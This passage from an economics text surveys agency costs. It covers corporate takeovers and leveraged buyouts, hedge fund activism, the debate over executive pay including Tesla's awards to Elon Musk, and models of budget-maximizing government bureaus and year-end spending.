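Grossman and Hart considered charters that let a successful raider take some value from the shareholders who refused to sell. He might, for example, have the company buy property from him at a high price. If he can take $15 a share in this way, a share that someone keeps is worth only $85, so shareholders will sell at $85. The raider then gains $150 million before his costs. To attract raiders, shareholders have to permit some of the self-dealing that Berle and Means feared, and the more they permit, the less a raider has to offer them.

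A raider can also buy some shares before announcing his plans. If he already owns 1 million shares that he bought at $70, he gains $30 million on them even if he pays $100 for the rest. Bebchuk (1988) showed in *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* that a low bid can succeed even without such a stake or any self-dealing. Takeovers are therefore possible, but the free-rider problem makes them less profitable, and a company can have considerable slack without attracting a bid.

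### What a leveraged buyout changes

In a leveraged buyout, a private equity firm buys control of a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company itself has to repay. Kaplan and Strömberg (2009), in *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity*, put the debt at 60 to 90 percent of the price. The rest comes mainly from a fund to which pension funds and other investors commit money for about ten years. The private equity firm manages the fund for a yearly fee, often about 2 percent, and usually a fifth of the profits.

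Debt makes it easier to give managers a large share of the company. An executive with $15 million could buy 1.5 percent of a debt-free company worth $1 billion. If the company owes $700 million, its shares are worth $300 million, and the same money buys 5 percent. Wasting $10 million of the company's money would then cost him $500,000 instead of $150,000. In 43 American buyouts that Kaplan and Strömberg examined, the median chief executive received 5.4 percent of the shares and options. Private equity firms also require managers to invest their own money, which the managers cannot take out until the fund sells the company or lists it on the stock market.

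After a buyout, the new owners supervise managers closely. Kaplan and Strömberg cite a study of 59 large British buyouts in which boards held twelve formal meetings a year and one-third of the chief executives lost their jobs within 100 days. Directors of listed companies often know less about the business than these owners and have less money at stake.

Jensen saw debt as a way to discipline managers, but Strömberg and Thomann (2026) report in *Private Equity Ownership and Firm Performance* that private equity firms rarely give this as a main reason for borrowing. They propose the simpler explanation that private equity is an expensive source of money and loans are cheaper.

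### Profits, productivity and jobs

Steven Kaplan (1989) studied American companies that private equity firms took off the stock market in the 1980s. The companies' operating income per dollar of sales rose by 10 to 20 percent, for example from 10 cents to 11 or 12 cents. Their cash flow after investment, also per dollar of sales, rose by about 40 percent, partly because they invested less. Opler (1992), in *Operating Performance in Leveraged Buyouts*, found a similar rise in profit margins, 11.6 percent, after the buyouts of 1985 to 1989.

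Kaplan found that results after the buyouts fell short of the forecasts published at the time. This makes it unlikely that managers had hidden good prospects to buy their companies cheaply, in which case profits would have risen even if they had run the companies no differently. Lower taxes accounted for some of the increase in the companies' value but did not affect operating income. Kaplan and Strömberg consider 10 to 20 percent of a firm's value a reasonable estimate of the tax savings from extra debt in the 1980s.

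The improvement may not have lasted. In Long and Ravenscraft's (1993) study of confidential census records for 209 buyouts, operating gains lasted three years. In the fourth and fifth years, performance was not significantly better than before the buyout, although the companies' debt had barely fallen. If debt alone had removed the slack, the gains should have lasted as long as the debt.

Plant records are less open to accounting tricks than profits are. Lichtenberg and Siegel (1989), in *The Effects of Leveraged Buyouts on Productivity and Related Aspects of Firm Behavior*, examined about 1,100 manufacturing plants that went through buyouts between 1981 and 1986. Productivity grew faster in these plants than in others in the same industry, and spending on nonproduction staff fell sharply relative to spending on production workers. Bertrand and Mullainathan found roughly the reverse after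 states passed antitakeover laws, when wages rose, especially for office workers, and productivity fell.

Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2019), in *The (Heterogenous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts*, compared thousands of American buyout targets from 1980 to 2013 with millions of other firms. Productivity gains were large on average, but the effect on employment depended on the type of deal. In the published version, employment over two years fell 12 percent after buyouts of listed companies and rose 15 percent after buyouts of private ones, both relative to similar firms.

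The job cuts at listed companies fit the idea that their managers had kept too many staff. Growth at private companies probably has other causes. Strömberg and Thomann explain that small private firms often cannot raise enough money, and that founders with most of their wealth in one company may avoid good but risky projects. A new owner can solve both problems without removing any agency slack, because a founder who owns the whole company works for himself.

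This matters because 63 percent of the deals in Strömberg and Thomann's data for 1990 to 2022 were buyouts of independent private firms, and only 4 percent (though 27 percent by value) were buyouts of listed companies. Another 12 percent were buyouts of corporate divisions. Some of these are "corporate orphans", which receive little attention or investment from headquarters. If such a division improves after a buyout, that suggests the parent company was managing it badly, not that the division's own managers were wasteful.

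### Broken promises

In 1988, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers objected that shareholders' gains from a hostile takeover can come at other people's expense. Employees and suppliers often rely on promises that aren't written into contracts. A worker might produce $50,000 a year throughout his career but accept $40,000 when he is young because he expects $60,000 when he is older. If a raider buys the company once the worker is earning $60,000 and cuts his pay to $50,000, the raider gains $10,000 a year without improving anything. Younger workers will then have less reason to trust such promises, so the company may find it harder to get people to learn skills that are useful only there.

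The older worker's extra $10,000 looks like slack to a shareholder, but it could also be a debt the company owes him, and payroll records don't show which it is. If it is a debt, a raider who never promised to pay it may be more willing to cut it than the old managers were.

Some of the evidence on pay supports the objection. Average earnings per worker fell by 1.7 percent after buyouts, according to the 2019 abstract of a study by Davis and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic effects of private equity buyouts* (2019). This largely eliminated the extra pay these workers had received compared with those at similar firms. But the fall is too small to explain most of the shareholders' gain. If a company worth $1 billion has a payroll of $400 million, a 1.7 percent cut saves $6.8 million a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, this is worth $68 million, less than a quarter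 of a typical 30 percent premium. The calculation leaves out the losses of workers who were dismissed.

Other studies found less harm to employees. Strömberg and Thomann cite research using American tax records which found that earnings fell mainly among employees who had owned part of the company and made large gains by selling it, while ordinary workers lost little or nothing. Lichtenberg and Siegel found that production workers' wage rates rose after the buyouts of the 1980s, and another study found fewer workplace injuries. However, employees became less satisfied with their pay and the company's culture.

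Customers can lose too, especially if they cannot easily judge quality. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) used Medicare records to study American nursing homes. Homes under private equity took in patients with lower health risks, which should have reduced their death rates. After allowing for how patients and homes were matched, the researchers estimated that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11 percent. They also found lower nurse staffing. The owners may have cut costs, but much of the saving came from reducing care rather than slack.

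The effect depends on the market. Strömberg and Thomann report a later study in which private equity owners increased nurse staffing and quality where nursing homes faced competition and quality ratings were public. Buyouts also tended to improve operations in restaurants, where customers can easily judge quality. Higher profits after a buyout are therefore better evidence of earlier slack if customers can notice a decline in quality and go elsewhere.

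### Activist shareholders

An activist investor buys a small part of a company and presses its managers to change course, for example by selling a division or paying out cash. He does not have to persuade the other shareholders to sell, but he faces another free-rider problem. If he owns 6 percent of the shares, he receives only 6 percent of the gain but pays the full cost of the campaign. If the campaign raises the company's value by $200 million, he gains $12 million, so he will not spend $15 million on it.

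*Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids* (Burkart and Lee, 2015) describes activism and hostile bids as opposite responses to these two problems. It also argues that activists can help by arranging a takeover by someone else. An activist may therefore be useful even without a plan for running the company.

Brav, Jiang and colleagues (2008) studied campaigns by American hedge funds from 2001 to 2006. The targets' share prices rose by about 7 percent more than the market around the announcement and did not fall back in the following year. The funds achieved at least part of what they wanted in about two-thirds of cases. The price rise might have reflected investors' expectations of a takeover, so Brav, Jiang and Kim (2015) looked at plant records. Productivity at the targets' plants improved in the three years after a campaign, and plants that the targets sold also did better under their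 new owners. Employees became more productive, but their wages did not rise.

DeHaan, Larcker and McClure (2019) found much weaker long-run results. Earlier studies had usually given every company the same weight. If a company worth $20 million gains 30 percent and one worth $2 billion loses 1 percent, the average return is 14.5 percent, but the shareholders together have lost $14 million. DeHaan and colleagues found that the positive long-run returns came from the smallest fifth of targets, which had an average value of $22 million. When they weighted companies by value, long-run returns did not differ significantly from zero. Activists may remove slack at some small companies, but the evidence that they do so at large ones is weak.

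### Why private equity did not take over

In *Eclipse of the Public Corporation* (1989), Jensen predicted that organizations built on buyouts would replace listed companies in much of the economy, though not growing companies that need more money than they earn. Within a few years the market for risky corporate debt had collapsed, and buyouts of listed companies had almost stopped.

Kahle and Stulz, writing for the LSE, report that the number of listed American companies later fell by half from its 1997 peak. But Doidge, Kahle and colleagues (2018) found in *Eclipse of the Public Corporation or Eclipse of the Public Markets?* that only some of Jensen's predictions had come true, and many listed companies remain very profitable. By 2021, private equity firms managed $6.9 trillion, equal to about 5 percent of the value of listed shares.

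Strömberg and Thomann explain this by the cost of private equity. Investors want an extra 2 to 3 percentage points a year because they cannot easily withdraw their money, and fees take another 5 to 7 points. If *C* is this extra cost and *L* is the fraction of the price that the buyer borrows, a buyout is worthwhile only if

extra yearly return on the company's assets ≥ (1 − *L*) × *C*.

If the extra cost is 9 points and debt finances two-thirds of the price, the new owner has to add 3 points a year. Over a typical six-year holding period, that is about 19 percent of the company's value, not counting any premium paid to the sellers. If lenders will finance only half the price, the required gain rises to 4.5 points a year. This fits Davis and colleagues' finding that productivity rises more after buyouts made when credit is tight, since only the more promising deals are then worth doing.

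Private equity firms have agency problems of their own. Strömberg and Thomann cite evidence that managers overstate the value of their holdings while raising money for their next fund. Funds with a lot of money left near the end of their investment period tend to buy companies from other private equity firms, and these purchases perform worse. Jensen had accused oil executives of similarly spending spare cash on poor investments. *The Agency Costs of Multi-Product Private Equity Suites* argues that private equity firms have become complex global conglomerates, so Jensen's case for private equity needs reassessment. Many firms now also sell companies to "continuation" funds that they manage themselves, which lets them keep a company after the original fund has to close.

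### How much slack the targets reveal

Buyers do not choose companies at random. If they choose the most wasteful ones, the gains will overstate the slack in an ordinary company, but they may also choose companies for other reasons. Bhide (1988) quotes the former chairman of the oil company Natomas, who thought most of the recent major targets had been reasonably or well managed. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Strömberg and Thomann give him some support. They report that the listed companies taken private after the 1980s tended to have few analysts following them and little trading in their shares. Buyers may therefore have profited because investors had undervalued these companies, not because managers had wasted money. In American buyouts of listed companies from 1990 to 2006, operating gains were modest even though investors earned high returns.

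Failed buyouts provide a partial test of whether buyers merely pick companies that were about to improve. If they did, the companies in failed deals should have improved too. Kaplan and Strömberg cite a 1994 study by Eli Ofek of attempted buyouts that managers supported but the board or shareholders rejected. These companies showed no unusual improvement afterward. However, boards may have rejected offers for the companies with the least to gain, so the comparison doesn't rule out selection.

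The best evidence of slack comes from the listed companies bought in the 1980s, where the operating gains amounted to perhaps one or two cents per dollar of sales. This is small compared with total costs but large compared with profit, so a modest improvement can benefit shareholders greatly. Ordinary companies of the time probably had less slack on average. But a company that attracts no buyer may still have considerable slack, since a private equity firm would lose money on a target whose value it could raise by only 10 percent.

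## Executive pay: incentive contract or managerial power

Private equity firms give a chief executive around 5 percent of the shares, so that he bears part of the cost of his waste. Shareholders of a listed company can try to achieve the same through the chief executive's pay. But the board writes the pay contract, and the chief executive may influence the board. Economists therefore disagree about whether executive pay reduces agency costs or is one of them.

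### Three dollars in a thousand

In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, Jensen and Murphy (1990) estimated that an American chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. The figure covers salary, bonus, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. Most of the $3.25 came from shares, even though most chief executives owned a trivial fraction of their companies.

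Whether $3.25 is too little depends on the decision. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its chief executive has $20 million of his own. If he wastes $10 million on a corporate jet, he loses $32,500, which is unlikely to stop him. If he makes a merger that lowers the company's value by 10 percent, he loses $3.25 million, or 16 percent of his wealth. With *s* for his share of any change in value (here 0.325 percent) and *V* for the value of the company,

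loss from wasting *W* dollars = *s* × *W*

loss from lowering the company's value by a fraction *x* = *s* × *x* × *V*.

The dollar measure, *s*, suits perquisites because a jet costs the same whatever the company's size. Strategy affects the whole company, so *s* × *V*, the amount the executive has at stake, is the better measure for strategic decisions. Large companies usually have a low *s* but a high *s* × *V*.

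Brian Hall and Jeffrey Liebman used the second approach in *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?*, with 15 years of data on the largest American firms. They included changes in the value of the shares and options executives already held, and found a very strong link between pay and performance. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks (2010) followed top executives of large American companies from 1936 to 2005. They found that the link was about as strong in the 1950s and 1960s as in the early 1980s, dipped slightly in the 1970s, and grew much stronger after the mid-1980s.

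A strong link between pay and performance does not prove that a contract is good for shareholders. A board that wanted to overpay its chief executive could do so with options and call them an incentive.

### Two accounts of the same contract

In the optimal contracting account, boards act for shareholders and choose pay that attracts and motivates executives at the lowest cost. The linear contract explains how strong the incentive should be, but not why total pay is so high. Gabaix and Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) attributes this to competition for scarce talent.

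Suppose two companies, worth $60 billion and $30 billion, are choosing between two candidates. The better candidate would add 0.02 percent more to the value of either company, which is $12 million for the larger company and $6 million for the smaller one. The larger company can outbid the smaller, but has to pay him at least $6 million more than the other candidate gets. If both companies become six times as valuable, this minimum rises to $36 million, although neither candidate has become better.

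Gabaix and Landier extend this to many companies and executives, with the best executive at the largest company, the second best at the second largest, and so on. In their main version,

pay = constant × (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of the executive's own company)^(1/3).

If one company becomes eight times as large, its chief executive's pay doubles. If all companies grow that much, every chief executive's pay rises eightfold, because rivals can also bid more for executives. Between 1980 and 2003, both the market value of large American companies and their chief executives' pay rose about sixfold, in line with this prediction.

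Small differences in talent could explain large differences in pay. Gabaix and Landier calculate that replacing the 250th best chief executive with the best would raise his company's value by only 0.016 percent, yet the best earns over 500 percent more. They inferred the difference in talent by calculating how large it would have to be to justify the pay they observed, so if executives are overpaid, the calculation overstates the difference.

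Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argue in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that executives influence their own pay. Directors want to keep their seats, and the chief executive often has a say in who is nominated. Directors also own few shares, so generosity costs them little. In this account, the outrage of investors and the press limits pay. Executives therefore prefer pay that outsiders find hard to see, such as generous pensions, or pay that looks like an incentive, a disguise Bebchuk and Fried call camouflage.

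| Question | If boards serve shareholders | If executives influence their own pay |
|---|---|---|
| Does pay rise with luck? | Only if luck also makes the executive more valuable, or is costly to filter out | Yes, especially under weak boards |
| Is pay open or disguised? | Open | Disguised where possible |
| Which companies pay most? | The largest | Those with weak boards and no large shareholder |
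| What moves pay over time? | The size of companies | Executives' influence and public tolerance |

### Pay for luck

An oil company's chief executive does not control the price of oil, so by Holmström's reasoning the board should compare him with the chief executives of other oil companies and pay him only for what he added.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) tested this on 51 American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. They first estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price could predict, then measured how pay responded to that part alone. When shareholders' wealth rose by 1 percent for any reason, pay rose by about 0.38 percent. When the oil price caused the rise, pay still went up by about 0.35 percent. Tests in other industries, which used exchange rates and industry averages as the source of luck, gave similar results.

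Optimal contracting can explain some of this. When oil is expensive, rival companies may offer more for people who know the business, so a board has to pay more to keep them. A board may also want its chief executive to respond quickly when the price changes. If so, bad luck should lower pay as much as good luck raises it. Garvey and Milbourn (2006) found that pay fell 25 to 45 percent less after bad luck than it rose after good luck, but Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020) found no such difference.

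Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 percent. This is harder to explain by rivals' offers, which should not depend on who sits on an executive's current board. Companies with large shareholders may also differ in other ways, but the result is what Bebchuk and Fried would expect.

### Backdated options

An option usually lets an executive buy shares at their price on the day of the grant. Suppose a board grants 100,000 options on June 30, when the shares trade at $60, but dates the documents June 5, when they traded at $45. The executive has already gained $1.5 million, but the documents show options with no immediate value.

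Erik Lie (2005) studied 5,977 option grants to chief executives from 1992 to 2002 and found that share prices tended to fall before the recorded grant date and rise after it. Lie suspected that companies had picked some of the dates afterward, because the whole stock market also tended to rise after them, which no executive could have foreseen. Executives who arranged to receive options just before good news about their company could explain only the rise in its own shares.

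In August 2002, American regulators began requiring companies to report option grants within two business days, which left little time to look back for a low price. Heron and Lie (2007) found that the pattern was much weaker afterward, and that what remained came mostly from the days between the grant and the report. They later estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 13.6 percent of grants to top executives between 1996 and 2005, and that 29.2 percent of companies had done so at least once.

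A board that wanted to give its chief executive $1.5 million could have done so openly. It may have kept the gift secret to avoid angering shareholders, but secrecy also brought accounting and tax advantages. Shareholders might have lost little if backdated options had merely replaced other pay, but Bebchuk, Grinstein and Peyer (2010) found that chief executives who received options dated on the lowest price of the month also tended to get more pay from other sources. These grants were more common where independent directors were not a majority and where the chief executive had served for a long time. This is strong evidence of managerial power at a substantial minority of companies, though the sums were too small to explain a sixfold rise in pay.

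### Pay and company size since the 1930s

Frydman and Saks's long-run record does not fit the matching model well. Executives' pay, after inflation, barely grew from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1970s, although companies grew rapidly. Over the next thirty years, companies grew at a similar rate, but pay rose sharply. Gabaix now limits his claim, writing in slides for the Nobel Symposium on Inequality (2022) that company size explains much of the variation in pay "since 1970s at least".

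The model has passed another test for that later period. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, added data from 2004 to 2011. Company values fell by 17 percent from 2007 to 2009, and pay fell by 28 percent. In the next two years, values rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. However, pay would follow much the same pattern at a company that granted its chief executive the same number of shares every year, whether or not anyone was competing to hire that executive.

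Managerial power doesn't easily explain the postwar decades either, unless executives then had less influence over boards or the public was less tolerant of high pay. In *Remuneration* (2004), Jensen and Murphy offered another explanation for the later rise in pay. As Gabaix and Landier summarize it, boards failed to understand the true cost of options. Directors who make this mistake overpay even when no one is influencing them.

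### What directors and investors say

Alex Edmans, Tom Gosling and Dirk Jenter (2023) surveyed British directors and investors about executive pay. Of the directors, 67 percent said they would sacrifice some shareholder value to avoid a controversy over pay. Directors named shareholders as the main source of pressure, which they said led to lower pay and more uniform contracts. Respondents also thought chief executives cared about pay mainly as a sign of fair recognition, and that reputation and inner motivation drove them more than money.

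These answers fit neither account well. Directors who feel pressure to pay less do not seem to be under the chief executive's control, but a board that gives up shareholder value to avoid conflict at the annual meeting is not writing the best contract. A survey is also a poor way to detect influence over boards, because few directors would admit to it or perhaps notice it.

Investors seldom vote down executive pay. American law has required regular advisory votes on it since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Steven Kaplan reports in *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States* that in 2011 more than 98 percent of the companies he examined won majority support.

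### Tesla's awards to Elon Musk

In March 2018, Tesla's board and shareholders approved options for its chief executive, Elon Musk, in 12 parts, each for 1 percent of the company's shares. The options depended on targets for market value and operations, all of which Tesla had met by early 2023 (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*). Musk would have received nothing from the award if Tesla had missed them all.

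But Musk already held about 22 percent of the company, so every $1,000 gain for shareholders brought him roughly $220, nearly 70 times Jensen and Murphy's figure. It is hard to see why he needed more incentive to raise the share price. A better argument for the award is that he also runs the rocket company SpaceX, and Tesla had to compete for his time.

A shareholder sued, and in 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery canceled the award, then worth about $56 billion according to Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package*. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Total Rescission Of Musk Pay*, the court found that Musk had controlled the transaction through his standing in the boardroom, and that the directors had misled shareholders about the award and had not proved it fair. In June 2024 a majority of the shareholders unconnected to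 Musk approved the award again, after being given the court's opinion, but the judge refused to restore it.

The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award on December 19, 2025, because canceling all of it would have left him unpaid for six years of work. The justices rejected the idea that the gain on his existing shares was payment enough, according to EIN Presswire's *What the Tesla Decision Means for Executive Compensation and Other Corporate Issues*. They added that a court could have reduced the award if it had had evidence of a fair amount. The justices said they had "varying views" on whether the defendants had done wrong (O'Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). Musk keeps the options, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether they were fair or whether he controlled Tesla.

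By then, Tesla had moved its incorporation to Texas and its shareholders had approved a much larger award. Under the terms described in the Irish Times' *Musk's trillion-dollar pay deal has a convenient escape clause* (2026), Musk can earn 424 million shares if Tesla reaches a market value of $8.5 trillion and meets 12 business targets. More than 75 percent of the votes in November 2025 supported the award. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts CEO Elon Musk's 2025 Stock Awards at $158.36 Billion* (2026) reports that the award was worth $132.3 billion when Tesla granted it. The rest of the $158.36 billion in the headline was an interim award that later became void.

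Musk's pay contract is meant to reward him for building robots and driverless taxis, but its business targets no longer apply if another company acquires Tesla. *Merging to the Moon*, a study reported by the Irish Times, assumes that Tesla's share price and earnings grow by 12 percent a year for a decade. It calculates that Musk would receive about $8 billion if Tesla remained independent and met only its target for vehicle deliveries, but $448 billion to $545 billion if a buyer paid a typical premium of 20 to 30 percent.

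This possibility matters in practice because Tesla and SpaceX are discussing a merger. Musk has withdrawn from the talks, but SpaceX has said that a deal would need his approval, according to CNA's *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger*. The companies had reached no agreement by Tesla's annual meeting on December 3, 2026. Shareholders at that meeting backed Tesla's executive pay for 2025, according to the Turkish report *Tesla Yönetim Kurulu Başkanı Denholm, SpaceX ile birleşmede henüz anlaşma yok dedi*. The vote was advisory, so it could neither secure nor cancel the award. Norway's sovereign wealth fund planned to vote against the pay, and Musk had earned none of the award's 12 parts when Tesla issued its documents for the meeting, according to tradingcenter.it's *Tesla, il fondo norvegese contesta i compensi ma sostiene 3 amministratori*. The Delaware ruling concerned only the 2018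 award.

Both awards reward luck as well as skill, because their market-value targets are not adjusted for rises in the whole stock market. *Merging to the Moon* covers 1.24 million stock awards from 1996 to 2022 and finds that companies did 15 to 30 percent worse than comparable ones in the years after similar "mega-grants". An earlier study, *Performance for pay?*, finds that companies in the top tenth for pay, adjusted for industry and size, had returns about 9 percent below normal over three years. Neither result proves that the pay caused the poor performance, because boards may be most generous after a run of success that was unlikely to last.

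### How both accounts can be true

Talent matching explains why large companies pay more and why pay followed share prices after 1980. It does not explain secret backdating or the effect of large shareholders on pay for luck, which managerial power explains better. Musk's awards partly fit both explanations. Shareholders who think a chief executive is irreplaceable may willingly pay him very large sums, and the same belief makes it hard for directors to refuse his demands.

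Gabaix and Landier object that if power explained the whole rise in pay since 1980, the average American chief executive would be stealing about 80 percent of what he earns. That may be implausible, but it counts only against the claim that power explains the whole rise. Their own model also shows how power at a few companies could raise pay at all of them. If a tenth of companies want to pay twice as much as their competitors, pay doubles everywhere, because the others have to match the offers. A faithful board then writes the best contract it can, but at a level of pay that weak boards elsewhere have raised. Comparing companies with weak and strong boards would miss most of this effect, since both pay more.

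Overpaying the chief executive is usually a small part of what shareholders can lose. At the 500 largest American companies, chief executives' pay came to about 0.5 percent of earnings between 1992 and 2003. The decisions a pay contract encourages can cost much more. Overpaying a chief executive by $5 million a year for 40 years would cost a company as much as paying $200 million too much for one competitor.

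## Budgets and waste in government agencies

A government agency cannot reward its officials with shares, and no corporate raider can buy it and replace them. Most agencies sell nothing, so a legislature cannot use profits to judge what its money achieves. Economists first tried to predict how far agencies would depart from the legislature's wishes by reasoning from officials' likely aims. More recently, they have used purchasing records to measure waste directly.

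### The budget-maximizing bureau

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that officials want the largest possible budget. They may care about salary, power, reputation or the public good, but he argued that a larger budget helps with all of these. He also assumed that a bureau offers the legislature a whole program for a total budget, which the legislature can accept or reject, instead of charging a price per unit. In his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, he concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast.

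Suppose the legislature values *Q* units of output at *aQ* − *bQ*², so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and each unit costs *c*. The legislature's net gain is *aQ* − *bQ*² − *cQ*, which is largest at

*Q* = (*a* − *c*)/2*b*.

The bureau, however, can ask for any budget up to *aQ* − *bQ*², since the legislature loses nothing by accepting. It expands its program until the largest budget it can get only just covers its costs. Setting *aQ* − *bQ*² equal to *cQ* gives

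*Q* = (*a* − *c*)/*b*,

which is twice the efficient output. The legislature's net gain is then zero.

For example, suppose a bridge inspection costs $100,000, and *Q* inspections are worth 150*Q* − 0.5*Q*² in thousands of dollars. The efficient number is 50, which cost $5 million and are worth $6.25 million. The inspectorate instead offers 100 inspections for $10 million, exactly what they are worth to the legislature. The legislature would rather have 50 for $5 million, so the inspectorate has to hide that option. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau in Niskanen's model does this by exaggerating the cost of any smaller program. If the inspectorate claims that 50 inspections would cost $7 million, the larger program looks better.

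This inspectorate carries out every inspection at the lowest possible cost, so an auditor would find nothing wrong. But the last 50 inspections cost $5 million and are worth only $3.75 million, a loss of $1.25 million.

The result changes when *a* is more than twice *c*. Output beyond *a*/2*b* adds nothing to what the legislature will pay, so the bureau stops there even though its budget exceeds its costs. If new equipment lowers the cost of an inspection to $60,000, the inspectorate does 150 inspections for $11.25 million, although they cost only $9 million. It has no reason to reveal the $2.25 million surplus, which Niskanen called "fat", or to cut costs further. He expected new bureaus to watch their costs closely, and older ones or those facing a rapid rise in demand not to care.

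Suppliers gain from large bureaus too. In Niskanen's numerical example, in which costs rise with output, a private monopoly makes 50 units, a competitive industry 100 and a bureau 167. Suppliers of labor and materials gain almost three times as much from the bureau as from the competitive industry, so he expected them to help the bureau lobby for money.

### Officials who prefer spare money

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger (1974) objected that officials gain little from a budget they must spend entirely on output. They argued that officials would rather have money left over for extra staff, travel or easier working conditions, much like the managers in Williamson's model. If a bureau cares only about this spare money, it maximizes *aQ* − *bQ*² − *cQ*, the same expression as the legislature's net gain. The bureau therefore produces the efficient output and keeps the whole gain for itself.

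| Who decides, and for what aim | Inspections | Budget | Minimum cost | Spare money | Legislature's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature that knows the costs | 50 | $5 million | $5 million | 0 | $1.25 million |
| Bureau that wants the largest budget | 100 | $10 million | $10 million | 0 | 0 |
| Bureau that wants the most spare money | 50 | $6.25 million | $5 million | $1.25 million | 0 |

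A bureau that wants both will fall somewhere between the last two rows. Cutting the program would help in the second row, but in the third it would eliminate inspections worth having.

In *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975), Niskanen largely accepted this correction and replaced the total budget with the discretionary budget, the part above the minimum cost. According to notes on the article at adambrown.info, he still thought the size of this surplus depended on how the bureaucracy rewards officials rather than on what Congress wanted.

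### What a legislature can do about it

In all these versions, the legislature knows what it wants but not how much that costs, and the bureau makes the offer. *Inefficiency of Bureaucracy* (2003), a textbook chapter, says politicians might put up with this because they gain little by promoting efficiency and can rarely tell whether a budget is too high.

The political scientists Miller and Moe objected in 1983 that the legislature has authority over the bureau and can change the terms. For example, it might hide how much it values the service and require the bureau to name a price per unit before the legislature decides how many units to buy. At $100,000 per inspection, the legislature in the example buys 50, for a budget of $5 million. If the inspectorate asks for $110,000 per inspection, the legislature buys only 40 and the budget falls to $4.4 million. An inspectorate that wants the largest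 budget therefore names its true cost, and output is efficient.

The remedy works less well when the service is cheap to provide. If an inspection costs $60,000, the inspectorate gets its largest budget by asking for $75,000 per inspection. The legislature then buys 75 inspections, when 90 would be efficient, so the bureau maximizes its budget but is too small. Legislators may also find it hard to hide what they want, since they campaign on it.

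Barry Weingast and Mark Moran (1983) found that the US Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases had followed the views of the Senate subcommittee that supervised it. The commission pursued businesses aggressively in the 1970s, and Congress restrained it at the end of the decade, after the subcommittee's membership changed. Many observers had instead concluded that Congress had neglected to supervise the commission and was finally bringing it under control.

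They pointed out that an agency that anticipates its committee's wishes seldom needs a public reprimand, so a lack of visible supervision can be a sign of control. It can also be a sign of neglect, which makes the theory of congressional control hard to test. Moe later argued that the theory paid too little attention to presidents, courts and the agencies themselves.

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) explained how legislators could supervise agencies with little effort by waiting for complaints from citizens and interest groups instead of inspecting agencies regularly. This works for a late pension payment, which the pensioner notices, but not for an overpriced box of paper, which costs each taxpayer almost nothing.

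A committee that oversees an agency may not want what voters want. Legislators from farming districts tend to seek seats on the agriculture committee, and they may want a larger farm program than the legislature as a whole does. If they do, even an agricultural agency that follows their instructions faithfully will spend too much, because the committee, rather than the agency, has departed from its principal's aims.

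### Whether officials want large budgets

Patrick Dunleavy, in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), questioned whether senior officials want big budgets. A senior official who fights for a larger budget does much of the work, but the new posts mostly go to people below him, and much of the money may pass straight through to contractors, benefit recipients or other public bodies. Dunleavy thought senior officials cared more about the kind of work they did, and would rather give policy advice in a small office close to ministers than manage thousands of clerks.

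Under Dunleavy's theory, officials would willingly give routine work to separate agencies or private contractors, whereas under Niskanen's they would resist. From 1988, British ministries moved much of their staff into executive agencies with little resistance from senior officials, which fits Dunleavy's theory better. But ministers also wanted this reform, so the officials may have just been obeying them.

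The evidence André Blais and Stéphane Dion assembled in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) shows that officials usually ask for more money than they had the year before. The evidence that they always get it, or that their salaries and careers benefit much when their bureaus grow, was much weaker. A request is also poor evidence of what someone wants, because a department that expects the finance ministry to cut every request by a tenth will ask for more than it needs, as the division heads did with their capital budgets.

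Later surveys asked officials more directly about the budgets they wanted. Julie Dolan (2002) found that senior executives in the US federal government wanted less spending than the general public did on most programs. Cynthia Bowling, Chung-Lae Cho and Deil Wright (2004) found in surveys of American state agency heads from 1964 to 1998 that many wanted no expansion of their own agencies. Officials may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they want a bigger agency, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that officials generally seek the largest budget.

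Niskanen proposed a different test, comparing a bureau's costs with those of a private firm that provides the same service, such as hospital care or garbage collection. He also suggested letting bureaus compete for each other's work, or paying the top 5 percent of a bureau's staff more when they produce a given output on a smaller budget. Officials could earn such a bonus by doing quicker, less careful inspections, which is an example of the measurement problem that Holmström and Milgrom later analyzed.

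### The last week of the year

Many agencies lose any money they have not spent by the end of the budget year. Since emergencies may arise, an agency has a reason to hold some money back. If none has arisen by the final weeks, it must spend the reserve quickly or give it up. Suppose it has $1 million left and the best project available is worth only $600,000. Returning the money would be better for taxpayers, but the agency would get nothing, and legislators might conclude that it needs less next year.

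Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending*, tested this question with records of US federal purchases. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, so that week accounted for about 9 percent of the year's purchases. If spending had been even, it would have accounted for 2 percent.

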